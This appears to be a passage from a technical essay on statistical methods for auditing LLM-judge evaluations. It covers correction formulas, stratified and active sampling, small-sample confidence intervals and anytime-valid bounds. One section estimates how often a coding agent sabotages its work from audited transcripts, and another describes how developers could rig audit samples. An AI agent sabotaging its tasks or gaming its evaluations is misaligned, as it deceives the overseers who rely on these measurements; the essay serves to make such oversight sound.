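The most detailed recent measurements come from machine translation, where researchers have years of human scores to compare with automatic metrics. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used six datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition. Each covered 11 to 17 translation systems, 25 to 35 metrics and at least 1,098 source texts. The goal was to estimate the difference in quality between two systems, so they correlated the difference in the systems' human scores on each text with the difference in their metric scores. They squared this correlation and averaged it over all pairs of systems to get the expected share of labels saved.

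The table shows the best metric on five of the datasets. The last column gives the correlation between the systems' average metric scores and their average human scores, which is the usual measure of a metric's quality.

| Translation task | Best metric | Labels saved | Correlation of system averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX XL | 15.5% | 0.94 |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX XXL | 13.5% | 0.95 |
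| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.94 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.99 |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi XXL | 10.1% | 0.99 |

A metric can thus rank systems almost perfectly and still save less than a fifth of the labels. It can rank them well because averaging over a thousand texts cancels most of its errors on individual texts, but the saving depends on how well it predicts which of two translations people will prefer for a particular text. BLEU, an old metric that counts matching words and phrases, saved between 0.3% and 1.4% of the labels on the four datasets from English-to-German through English-to-Chinese. These metrics all date from 2023 or earlier, so a current language model might save considerably more.

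Gao and colleagues checked the theory by repeatedly drawing samples and counting how many labels a test needed to detect a real difference 80% of the time. Across metrics, the correlation between predicted and actual label savings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

The choice of texts sometimes mattered more than the choice of metric. For English to German, testing the two systems on different texts instead of the same ones more than doubled the variance of a comparison based on human scores, while the best metric removed only 15.5% of the variance. For English to Chinese, using different texts raised the variance by just 16%. Using the same texts doesn't always help as much as it did for German, but it takes no extra work when both systems can answer the same prompts.

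In very small samples, some of the apparent saving is not real, because the analyst has to estimate the correlation from the same few labels, and an overestimate makes the reported margin too narrow. Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 20 labels and a true correlation of 0.7. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 10% of the time with normal data and 12% with heavy-tailed data. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences and recomputes the whole estimate each time, had a false positive rate close to 5%.

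For chatbots, the evidence is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. The judges' estimated error rates imply squared correlations of about 2% to 22%. The tuned corrections gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The textbook formula gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points for the 41 to 49 votes alone, so the judges did not visibly improve precision at this sample size. This is a demanding test, because individual people's preferences between two good answers are hard for anyone to predict.

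When a judge rates on a scale, the relationship between its rating and the human score may be curved, and an evaluator can sometimes raise $\rho^2$ by accounting for the curve, without finding a better judge. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with a three-level rating, estimating the average human score separately at each level gave narrower intervals than a straight-line correction, and both methods had correct coverage.

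An audit can also combine judges. The gain in precision then depends on the share of variance that all their scores explain together, so a second judge helps only if its scores add information that the first judge's scores lack. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for cost. Its method sets how many cases to send to each combination of judges and how to weight the results, within a fixed budget. In three language-model evaluations, the method had lower error than the existing methods tested. It relied on the cheap judges when the budget was small and added the expensive ones as the budget grew.

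### Correcting with the judge's error rates

All of these methods estimate how far the judge's score is from the human label. A different tradition estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the test's sensitivity and specificity, which for a judge are $q_1$, the share of good answers it passes, and $q_0$, the share of bad answers it fails. The formula solves the earlier equation for the judge's expected pass rate $p$:

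$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{RG}} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), and give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in all three estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of the same kind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate, and allows them to differ between regions of the output space.

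In the running example, the judge passed 316 of the 324 good outputs and failed 32 of the 76 bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.975 and its specificity is 0.421. With a raw score of 90%, the formula gives $0.321/0.396$, or 81%, the same as the average correction. But the formula's margin of error is 6.5 points, compared with 3.3 for the tuned correction and 3.8 for the 400 labels alone, so an evaluator using this formula would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

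Chen and colleagues prove that this ordering is general. They compare the Rogan-Gladen formula with the plain average correction, PPI, when a random sample of the cases has labels and the formula's denominator, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is positive. Writing $N_u$ for the number of unlabelled cases, the large-sample variances are

$$V_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N_u} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-S)}{n}, \qquad V_{\mathrm{RG}} = \frac{1}{J^2}\Bigl[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N_u} + \frac{E\{\mathrm{Var}(S\mid Y)\}}{n}\Bigr].$$

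Since $J$ is at most 1, dividing by $J^2$ cannot make the term in $N_u$ smaller. For the term in $n$, we need $E\{\mathrm{Var}(S\mid Y)\}$ to be at least $J^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y-S)$. Chen and colleagues prove this with computer algebra, but it can also be proved by hand. The variance of $Y - S$ equals $E\{\mathrm{Var}(S\mid Y)\} + (1-J)^2\theta(1-\theta)$. Both $q_0$ and $q_1$ are at least $J$, so $E\{\mathrm{Var}(S\mid Y)\}$ is at least $J(1-J)\theta(1-\theta)$, and the inequality follows. The PPI and Rogan-Gladen variances are equal only for a perfect judge. In the example, $J$ is 0.396, and the numerators over $n$ are 0.122 for PPI and 0.42 for Rogan-Gladen.

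The formula is imprecise partly because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Those labels are also direct evidence about the pass rate, since people passed 81% of a random sample. Fitting the pass rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood uses that evidence. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is as precise in large samples as the tuned correction. Modelling the judge's errors is therefore fine as long as the analyst uses all the data.

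Rogan-Gladen intervals lose a lot of precision when the judge is weak. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, when the judge was right only 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, these intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned correction. On the Chatbot Arena data, they were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to rule out much.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the higher variance and work out when the formula is more precise than human labels alone. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers and has scored an unlimited number of them. The formula can then help only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the formula helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. They argue for the formula because of a different advantage, which appears when the labels come from somewhere other than the cases under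 evaluation.

### Old labels and a new system

Suppose the evaluator tests a second system and reuses the 400 labels from the first instead of buying new ones. The new system's true pass rate is 60%. The judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before, passing 97.5% of the good answers and 57.9% of the bad ones, so the raw score is about 82%.

The average correction subtracts the old surplus of nine points and gives 73%. This is 13 points too high, because the surplus depends on how many bad answers the judge could pass, and the new system produces twice as many. The tuned correction does slightly worse, at 75%, because it pulls the estimate towards the first system's human pass rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives $(0.817 - 0.579)/0.396$, which is 60%.

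Lee and colleagues trace this to what each method assumes stays constant. The average correction requires the average residual to be the same in the old and new cases. Another correction uses the share of outputs that people pass among those the judge passes, and the same share among those it fails. It requires both shares to stay the same, but they change with the pass rate. Rogan-Gladen requires only the judge's error rates to stay the same. In their simulation, the true pass rate was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data, and only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

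They consider constant error rates realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets. But the error rates also depend on what the judge reads. A better system's remaining mistakes may be subtler, and the judge may miss more mistakes from a system trained to sound confident. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini judged with the same instructions throughout, and one of the two models was always Claude Opus 4. Its estimated specificity was 0.74 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only 20 to 30 votes, so some of the variation is chance, but the data don't support assuming that error rates stay constant.

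The table shows how the new system's estimate changes with the judge's specificity while the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.975. The true pass rate is 60% in every column.

| Method, using the old labels | Specificity still 0.42 | Falls to 0.30 | Rises to 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's raw score | 82% | 87% | 75% |
| Average correction | 73% | 78% | 66% |
| Tuned correction | 75% | 79% | 71% |
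| Rogan-Gladen | 60% | 72% | 42% |

If specificity falls, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is 12 points too high but still the closest to the truth. If specificity rises, the estimate is 18 points too low, and even the raw score is closer. The formula divides by 0.396, which multiplies any unexpected change in the judge's pass rate by 2.5. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which helps if the groups capture what has changed. Other differences between old labels and new cases cause further problems, discussed in a later section.

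Even when the old error rates carry over to the new system, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of 60% has a margin of nearly 12 points, mostly because the specificity is estimated from only 76 bad answers. A fresh random sample of 68 labels from the new system would be equally precise without the judge, and about 51 would be enough with the tuned correction. Neither method requires any assumption about the old error rates. The Rogan-Gladen formula makes more sense for an evaluator with dozens of versions to compare and no budget to label each one. Fresh labels on a few of those versions would then show whether the judge's error rates are stable enough to use for the rest.

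## Drawing the audit sample

Every valid interval so far has relied on known sampling probabilities, because the labels alone establish very little. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) bounds the true pass rate without assuming anything about the unlabelled cases. In the running example, people labelled 400 of 10,000 outputs and passed 324. The pass rate for the whole set could be as low as 3.2%, if every unlabelled output fails, or as high as 99.2%, if every one passes. Narrowing that range to 81%, plus or minus about three points, depends entirely on how the evaluator chose the 400.

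### Making the probabilities known

The frame is the list of cases from which the evaluator draws the sample. It should contain every output that the claim covers, including those where the run crashed or the judge returned no score, and it has to be final before the draw. An output added later had zero probability of selection, which weighting cannot correct.

A computer then picks the cases using a random seed, a starting number for the random draw. Anyone who has the seed, the code and the frame in its original order can reproduce the list of 400. The evaluator also needs to save the probability each case had at the time of the draw, whether or not the case was selected.

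The easiest way to bias a well-drawn sample is to replace cases that are hard to grade. Suppose a tenth of the outputs are long and tedious to grade, people would pass only half of them, and the labellers swap each one for a shorter output. The long outputs then have no real chance of being labelled, whatever selection probability the log records. The other nine tenths have a pass rate of 84.4%, so the audit overestimates the pass rate by 3.4 points on average, and a 95% interval from the 400 labels contains the true 81% only about half the time. A selected case therefore has to stay in the sample even if nobody manages to label it. A later section explains how to handle missing labels.

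If the budget may grow, the evaluator can shuffle the whole frame once and label the cases in that order. The first 400 cases are a simple random sample, and so are the first 600, as long as the labels don't influence when labelling stops.

### Who controls the draw

A recorded seed makes a draw repeatable but doesn't prove it was the only one. A developer that already knows roughly which of its outputs are bad, perhaps from private labels, could try 20 seeds and submit the most favorable sample. Nothing in the log would reveal this. The best of 20 estimates is on average 1.9 standard errors too high, about three points here, and its 95% interval misses the true value 40% of the time.

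The same problem affects other choices in an evaluation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that standard confidence intervals ignore variation from prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge, and that developers can optimise against this noise instead of improving their models. A developer that controls the judge's prompt, the frame and the seed has many chances to do so, even without intending to cheat.

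Doing the steps in the right order can prevent most of this. The developer first fixes the frame, including all outputs and judge scores, and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. After receiving the fingerprint, the auditor chooses the seed, or both sides take it from something neither can predict, such as the next public lottery result. The auditor then sends the selected cases to labellers the developer did not pick.

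According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. For a judged evaluation, that access would have to include the complete frame, the versions of the system and the judge, the judge's prompt, the sampling code and probabilities, and every label, including failed attempts. The auditor can then rerun the draw and compare the sample with the frame. If the judge passed 90% of the frame but 96% of a simple random sample of 400, the gap would be about four standard errors, which a fair draw would almost never produce.

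Omissions from the frame are harder to detect. To find them, the auditor needs to compare the frame with an independent count, such as one from server logs or billing records. Another option is to withhold the test cases from the developer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme in which NIST tests submitted models on blind data.

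### What NIST AI 800-2 asks for

NIST's guidance on reporting benchmark results, AI 800-2, is an initial public draft from 30 January 2026. NIST invited comments until 31 March in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document on automated evaluations, still linked to the draft. The practices are voluntary and cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. AI 800-3, the NIST report discussed earlier, is more specific about uncertainty.

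Requiring only a confidence interval is a weak requirement when a judge does the scoring, because the interval can exclude the true value, as the textbook interval around the judge's raw score does in the running example. A useful report on a judged benchmark would also give the size of the frame, the sampling design, the number of labels and the average residual.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 18 civil-rights and civil-society organisations signed, asks NIST to recommend human review in high-stakes fields such as housing and lending. When the Alliance tested how language models recommend homes, manual checks of the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter also warns that a provider may retire the judge model and break the evaluation,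 which is another reason to store the judge's scores with the frame.

### Simple and stratified samples

In a simple random sample of 400, every set of 400 cases has the same chance of selection. A stratified sample divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of cases at random from each. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ cases and gets $n_h$ labels, each of its cases has a sampling probability of $n_h/N_h$, and the estimate is

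$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar Y_h,$$

where $\bar Y_h$ is the average label in the stratum. This is the same estimator as before. When the strata are the judge's verdicts, every case in a stratum has the same prediction, so the predictions cancel and the judge matters only through the sizes of the strata.

In the running example, the judge passed 9,000 outputs and flagged the other 1,000 as failures. People would pass 87.8% of the passed outputs and 20% of the flagged ones. The table compares two ways of allocating 400 labels. Standard errors are in percentage points and refer to the wider population.

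| | 200 passed, 200 flagged | 360 passed, 40 flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that each passed case represents | 45 | 25 |
| Outputs that each flagged case represents | 5 | 25 |
| Standard error of the overall pass rate | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Standard error of the pass rate among flagged outputs | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Bad outputs that people can expect to find | 184 | 76 |

For the overall pass rate, the equal split is less precise than a simple random sample of 400 with no judge, which has a standard error of 2.0 points. The passed outputs make up 90% of the frame and contribute most of the uncertainty, so moving 160 labels from them to the flagged outputs adds far more error than it removes. The analyst also has to weight the labels, because their plain average under the equal split, about 54%, would not estimate the overall pass rate.

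The equal split finds more than twice as many bad outputs, which helps a developer who wants to fix them, and it measures the judge's false alarms much more precisely. Labelling only flagged outputs would be a mistake, though, because by these figures the judge passed 1,100 of the 1,900 bad outputs in the frame.

The proportional split, 360 unflagged cases and 40 flagged ones, is as precise as a simple random sample with the tuned correction, since both use the judge's verdict in the same way. Stratifying mainly fixes the number of flagged cases at 40 instead of leaving it to chance.

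### How unequal the rates should be

The allocation that minimises the variance for a fixed number of labels is Neyman's rule, from 1934:

$$n_h \propto N_h S_h,$$

where $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the residuals in the stratum. Here it gives 352 labels to the passed outputs and 48 to the flagged ones, and the standard error is still 1.7. With a better judge the rule matters more. If people agreed with 99% of the judge's passes and only half of its flags, the best split would be 257 and 143, and the standard error would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. So it pays to oversample flagged cases when the judge's passes are almost always right.

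Kim works through a case with two strata of 500 outputs each. The judge's scores explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in the first stratum and 30% in the second, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 human ratings. The design with the fewest labels takes 33 from the first stratum and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195 labels for the same precision.

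That comparison makes stratification look better than it is. The design with 195 labels puts 150 of them where the judge is reliable, when more should go where it is unreliable. Sampling both strata at the same rate would take about 101 labels by Kim's formula, so the best design saves about 7% over a uniform rate. Across the configurations Kim examined, this saving was at most 12.9%, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other. With 0.6 and 0.3, it was just over 2%.

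The savings are small because the rule sets sampling rates in proportion to residual standard deviations, so a stratum with four times the residual variance should get only twice the sampling rate. The estimate's variance also changes slowly near the best allocation.

An evaluator also has to estimate $S_h$. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, do this during labelling. Their method assigns each new label to the task where it is expected to reduce the error most for its cost, with some extra weight for tasks about which little is known so far. They tested it on a survey of over 2,000 people, with a language model predicting the answers to 68 questions. The residual variance differed tenfold between questions, yet the method saved at most 4.5% of the labels compared with labelling every question equally. On synthetic data it saved up to 22.7%. Each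 question had its own average to estimate, so the closest parallel is an evaluation that reports many behaviours separately.

### Sampling case by case

An evaluator can also give every output its own probability and decide each one by a separate random draw. The variance formula for such draws contains the sum of $(Y_i - m(X_i))^2/\pi_i$, so the ideal probability is proportional to the size of the residual. Nobody knows the residual before labelling, but the evaluator can predict its square, $v_i$, and set

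$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{v_i}.$$

This is active sampling, which concentrates labels where the judge seems likely to be wrong. If a judge gives an accurate probability $p$ that an answer is good, then $v$ is $p(1-p)$. An answer at 50% should get five times the sampling rate of one at 99%.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, credit the idea to Zrnic and Candès, who published it in 2024 as active inference, and cite a 2025 method by Gligorić and colleagues that samples according to a language model's confidence. In their own version, Mehrotra and colleagues look for groups of people whose opinions the model predicts badly. They start with a uniform sample, use those labels to learn how the model's squared error depends on the raters' age, gender and education, and then sample in batches, updating the error predictions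 after each batch.

One test of active sampling used ratings of how polite or offensive a text is. GPT-5.2 was worst at predicting the ratings of people aged 50 and over. Active sampling reduced the average error for that group from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points on politeness and from 5.6 to 5.2 on offensiveness. Averaged over all age groups, though, its error was higher than that of uniform sampling, at 7.1 points against 6.4 on politeness and 6.0 against 3.9 on offensiveness. These are averages over only 20 trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The stated aim is to achieve gains in particular groups, not across all of them.

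Their sampling rule may explain part of the overall loss, because it makes the probability proportional to the predicted squared error itself, without the square root. For a single overall average, that rule has no advantage even when the predictions are perfect. With $\pi_i = n v_i/\sum_j v_j$, the sum that determines the variance is

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{N}{n}\sum_i v_i,$$

exactly what uniform sampling gives. Suppose half the cases have four times the expected squared error of the rest. Sampling them at twice the rate saves 10% of the labels, sampling them at four times the rate saves nothing, and any higher rate is worse than uniform.

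Active sampling keeps the estimate unbiased if each case's sampling probability depends only on earlier labels and the evaluator logs that probability before the draw. An analyst who recomputes the probabilities at the end with the final error predictor will use the wrong weights.

### Very small probabilities

The main danger in active sampling is a judge that is confident and wrong. Suppose an evaluator has a frame of 100,000 outputs and a budget of 400 labels. The judge's confidence is high for half the outputs, so the evaluator samples those at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest at 7 in 1,000. If a sampled output that the judge confidently passed is actually a failure, its residual of −1 has a weight of 1,000. That single label lowers the estimated pass rate by 1,000/100,000, or one percentage point. Under uniform sampling, it would lower the estimate by a quarter of a percentage point.

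Usually the audit finds no such case. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of the outputs it is sure of. That is 500 failures, worth half a point of the overall score. The audit will find none of them in 61% of draws, and then the estimate is typically half a point too high. The reported margin is also too narrow, because the analyst calculates it from sampled residuals that include none of these failures. In most of the other draws, the audit finds one failure and the estimate is a point lower. Although the estimator is still unbiased over many draws, an evaluator has only one sample and can't average out these errors.

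Confidence scores are a poor basis for setting such low sampling rates. Choi and colleagues had eight models rate their confidence in their own answers to MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with questions about images. All eight were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 points and the worst model by 60. A judge's stated confidence in its scores could be equally far off. The square-root rule samples a case with 99.99% stated confidence at one-fiftieth the rate of a case with 50% confidence.

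The simplest remedy is to set a minimum sampling probability by spreading part of the budget evenly over the frame and using the rest for active sampling. Mehrotra and colleagues do this by mixing their predicted errors with a uniform distribution. If a share $\varepsilon$ of $n$ labels is uniform, every probability is at least $\varepsilon n/N$, and no single pass/fail label can move the estimate by more than $1/(\varepsilon n)$. With half of 400 labels spread evenly, that limit is half a percentage point. Even if the error predictions are bad, the variance is then at most about twice that of uniform sampling.

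Capping the weights after the draw is riskier. If the analyst treats every weight above 250 as 250, each failure in the example counts for a quarter of what it should. The estimate is then about 0.4 points too high on average, and repeating the audit would not remove the error. It is better to set the floor beforehand and publish the largest weight with the result.

### Direct audits against judged ones

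In October 2026 Choi and colleagues compared two uses of the same labelling budget. One was a direct audit, in which people check a sample of the answers without a judge. The other used the labels to measure a judge's error rates and then corrected its verdicts on a larger set. The researchers tested both on MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, multiple-choice benchmarks with known answers, so they could simulate the audits and compare the estimates with the true values.

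The direct audit stratified the answers by the tested model's stated confidence. Badly calibrated confidence doesn't invalidate the estimate, because it is only used to sort answers into groups, and the answers to label are drawn at random within each group. GPT-5.5 had a true accuracy of 80.5% on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every stratum got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each got a number proportional to its size. Neyman's rule, using the true variances, reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41 points.

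The textbook formula gives about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of 200. For the same precision, proportional allocation therefore needed about a fifth fewer labels than a simple random sample, while equal allocation needed nearly three times as many. Most answers fell into a few large strata, so equal allocation used much of the sample on small ones, as in the two-stratum example above.

Using a model as a judge rarely reduced the number of human labels needed. Eight models each judged the other seven, giving 56 pairs per benchmark. Even assuming unlimited free judgments and the ideal mix of good and bad answers for measuring error rates, the judge saved labels in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where a direct audit would need 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers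 84% of the time, yet using it would take four times as many labels as a direct audit. In the six pairs where the judge saved labels, it saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55.

These results are evidence against the Rogan-Gladen-type formula, which the study uses to correct the verdicts, more than against judges in general. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge was right 70% of the time, accepting 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Those figures imply that about 41% of the answers were correct and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth was about 0.20. With the study's formula, such a judge would require about four times as many labels as a direct audit. With the tuned correction and plenty of judged answers, it would require about 20% fewer labels than a direct audit.

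## Few labels, rare failures and repeated looks

The corrected score is unbiased whether the evaluator labels 15 outputs or 15,000, because the proof uses only the random draw. Its confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, has 95% coverage only if the estimate's distribution across samples is roughly normal and the labels give a good estimate of its spread. Both conditions hold well in the running example, where people failed 76 of 400 outputs. With few labels or few failures, they can break down, and coverage can then fall much further below 95% than the few points in Tan's simulations.

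### No failures in 300 labels

Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen transcripts of a coding agent and find no sabotage. The estimated rate is 0%. Since the labels don't vary, the standard error is also zero, and the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, as it would after only three transcripts with no sabotage.

An exact upper bound is the highest true rate at which a clean sample would not be surprising. If a share $p$ of all transcripts contain sabotage, the chance that 300 random ones are all clean is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. For $n$ clean labels the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean labels.

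If the true rate is 0.5%, 22% of samples of 300 contain no sabotage. The textbook interval misses the true rate in all of those samples, which lowers its coverage to about 78%. Nearly all its misses are too low, so the system looks safer than it is.

Running the judge on a million more transcripts doesn't help if it can't detect sabotage. If it passes every transcript, and people also passed all 300 that they labelled, then every residual is zero and the corrected interval again has zero width. We can conclude from the labels only that the judge misses sabotage in at most about 1% of transcripts. Its verdicts on the unlabelled transcripts can't lower that figure, because it would pass them with or without sabotage.

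A judge that catches some of the sabotage does better. Suppose it flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and people read all 100 and find sabotage in 60. They then label a random 200 of the other 9,900 and find none. The flagged transcripts contribute exactly 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate, but the rest could still contribute up to 1.5 points, for an upper bound of 2.1%. The judge has found many cases that a random sample would have missed, but people still need to label a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to bound how many cases the judge missed.

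Software can hide this problem. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) presents the Python package evalstats and warns in a footnote that the correction treats perfect agreement in the labelled sample as proof of a perfect judge. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases for each system, one where the judge scores too high and one where it scores too low. For pass/fail labels, this gives a margin of about $1.96\sqrt{2}/n$, or $2.8/n$, which is close to the exact bound.

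### Coverage with 15 to 100 labels

The September 2026 study behind evalstats tested which confidence intervals work in small evaluations. The first set of simulations had no judge. For pass/fail data, Arawjo generated samples from systems with 12 different true pass rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions per setting. The study computed 11 kinds of interval from each sample and counted how often each kind contained the true rate, which is its coverage. The table shows the average coverage of four of these kinds, in percent. The bootstrap recomputes the average on many random resamples of the same data.

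| Labels | Textbook | Bootstrap | Wilson | Jeffreys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| 30 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 95.9 | 95.0 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| 80 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 95.1 |

Much of the shortfall comes from samples with no variation. With a failure rate of 2%, a sample of 15 has a 74% chance of containing no failures. Resampling 15 passes produces only passes, so the bootstrap has the same defect as the textbook interval.

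The Wilson interval avoids this problem by computing the standard error at each candidate pass rate instead of at the observed one. After 300 labels with no failures, its upper limit on the failure rate is 1.3%. Its coverage in the worst setting was 90.8%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, a two-sided version of the bound above, had at least 95% coverage in every setting but was about 10% wider than Wilson's on average.

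The textbook interval did better on real benchmark results than on artificial pass rates. Arawjo drew small samples from large benchmarks and used the full benchmark average as the truth. The interval covered that average 84.9% of the time with 15 questions and 94.9% with 100. Many of the artificial pass rates are extreme, so an evaluator of a system with a middling pass rate should expect coverage closer to the real benchmark figures.

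For scores on a continuous scale, the ordinary t-interval contained the true value 87.9% of the time with 15 labels and 94.0% with 100. Coverage for a t-interval computed on the log-odds scale stayed at about 95% throughout. For comparing two systems on the same pass/fail questions, the Bonett-Price interval, an adjusted version of the textbook interval, had average coverage between 96.7% and 99.2% at every sample size. The bootstrap's coverage in these comparisons was 62.9% with 15 questions and only 88.6% with 100.

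Arawjo tested the judge-corrected intervals in separate simulations, using artificial judges that were noisy, favoured one system, preferred long answers or avoided the ends of the scale. Arawjo also used real scores from language models alongside human labels, for example on translations and app reviews. The corrected Wilson, Bonett-Price and log-odds intervals had coverage close to 95% or higher. Arawjo reports these results by scenario, not by number of labels, so they don't show whether coverage falls at the smallest sample sizes. The main simulations of biased judges also used pass/fail data with a 50% pass rate, so they are weak evidence about rare failures.

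Nine corrected significance tests, with 15, 30 or 80 labels, gave false positives in 4.4% to 5.3% of trials on average, against a target of 5%. Tests on the raw judge scores averaged 15% to 17%. The corrected tests reached 10% to 12.5% in their worst settings, but each setting had only 200 trials, and with about 2,000 settings, chance alone would produce a worst rate of about 11%.

Part of this success comes from changes to the tuned correction. With 15 to 50 labels, the estimated coefficient $\lambda$ is noisy, so Evalstats pulls it towards a second estimate, the share of bootstrap resamples in which the coefficient is at least one half. It also widens the interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty. The two estimates have equal weight at 20 labels, and the second gets less weight as the number of labels grows. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels,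 and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per system.

On five-point rating scales, false positives from raw judge scores were most common when the judge's agreement with people was very high, around 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures. This can happen because a judge that slightly favours one system creates a false difference in scores, which random errors partly hide. A more consistent judge has less random error, so the false difference is easier to detect.

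In a demonstration, six language models graded 860 real essays by pupils learning English, on four topics. The models' average grade had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, and a test on the models' raw grades found a significant difference between topics ($p = 0.0002$). The trained raters' own scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference ($p = 0.47$). Arawjo then made 300 draws of 30 human labels per topic, and the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of the draws.

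### Checking the results as they come in

All these intervals require the evaluator to choose the number of labels in advance. In practice, people check after each batch and stop when the results seem clear enough. If labels arrive in ten equal batches and the evaluator computes a 95% interval after each one, the chance that at least one interval misses the truth is about 19%. Rare failures make this worse. A rule such as "stop when the interval is narrower than two points" ends the audit at the first look if the first batch contains no failures, because the textbook interval then has zero width.

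Some bounds are valid at every sample size without a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the 34-point margin for inverse weighting in the earlier section, requires only that scores have known limits. With 400 labels and no judge, it gives a margin of 6.8 points, compared with 3.8 from the textbook formula. With the plain judge correction, the margin is 13.6 points, because residuals can range from −1 to 1 and the inequality doesn't account for most of them being small. The evaluator still has to fix the sample size in advance.

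A confidence sequence removes that restriction. It is a series of intervals, one after each case, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, a property known as anytime validity. One way to build such a sequence is by imaginary betting. For each candidate value $\mu$, a gambler starts with \$1 and bets that the true mean is something else. After $n$ cases, the gambler's wealth and the set of surviving candidates are

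$$E_n(\mu) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl\{1+\beta_t\,(Z_t-\mu)\bigr\}, \qquad C_n = \{\mu : E_n(\mu) < 1/\alpha\}.$$

Here $Z_t$ is what case $t$ contributes to the estimate, either its label alone or the judge's prediction plus the weighted residual. The gambler chooses the stake $\beta_t$ before seeing the case and keeps it small enough that wealth can't go negative. If $\mu$ is the true mean, the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning \$1 into \$20. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the evaluator discards each candidate $\mu$ if the gambler betting against it reaches \$20.

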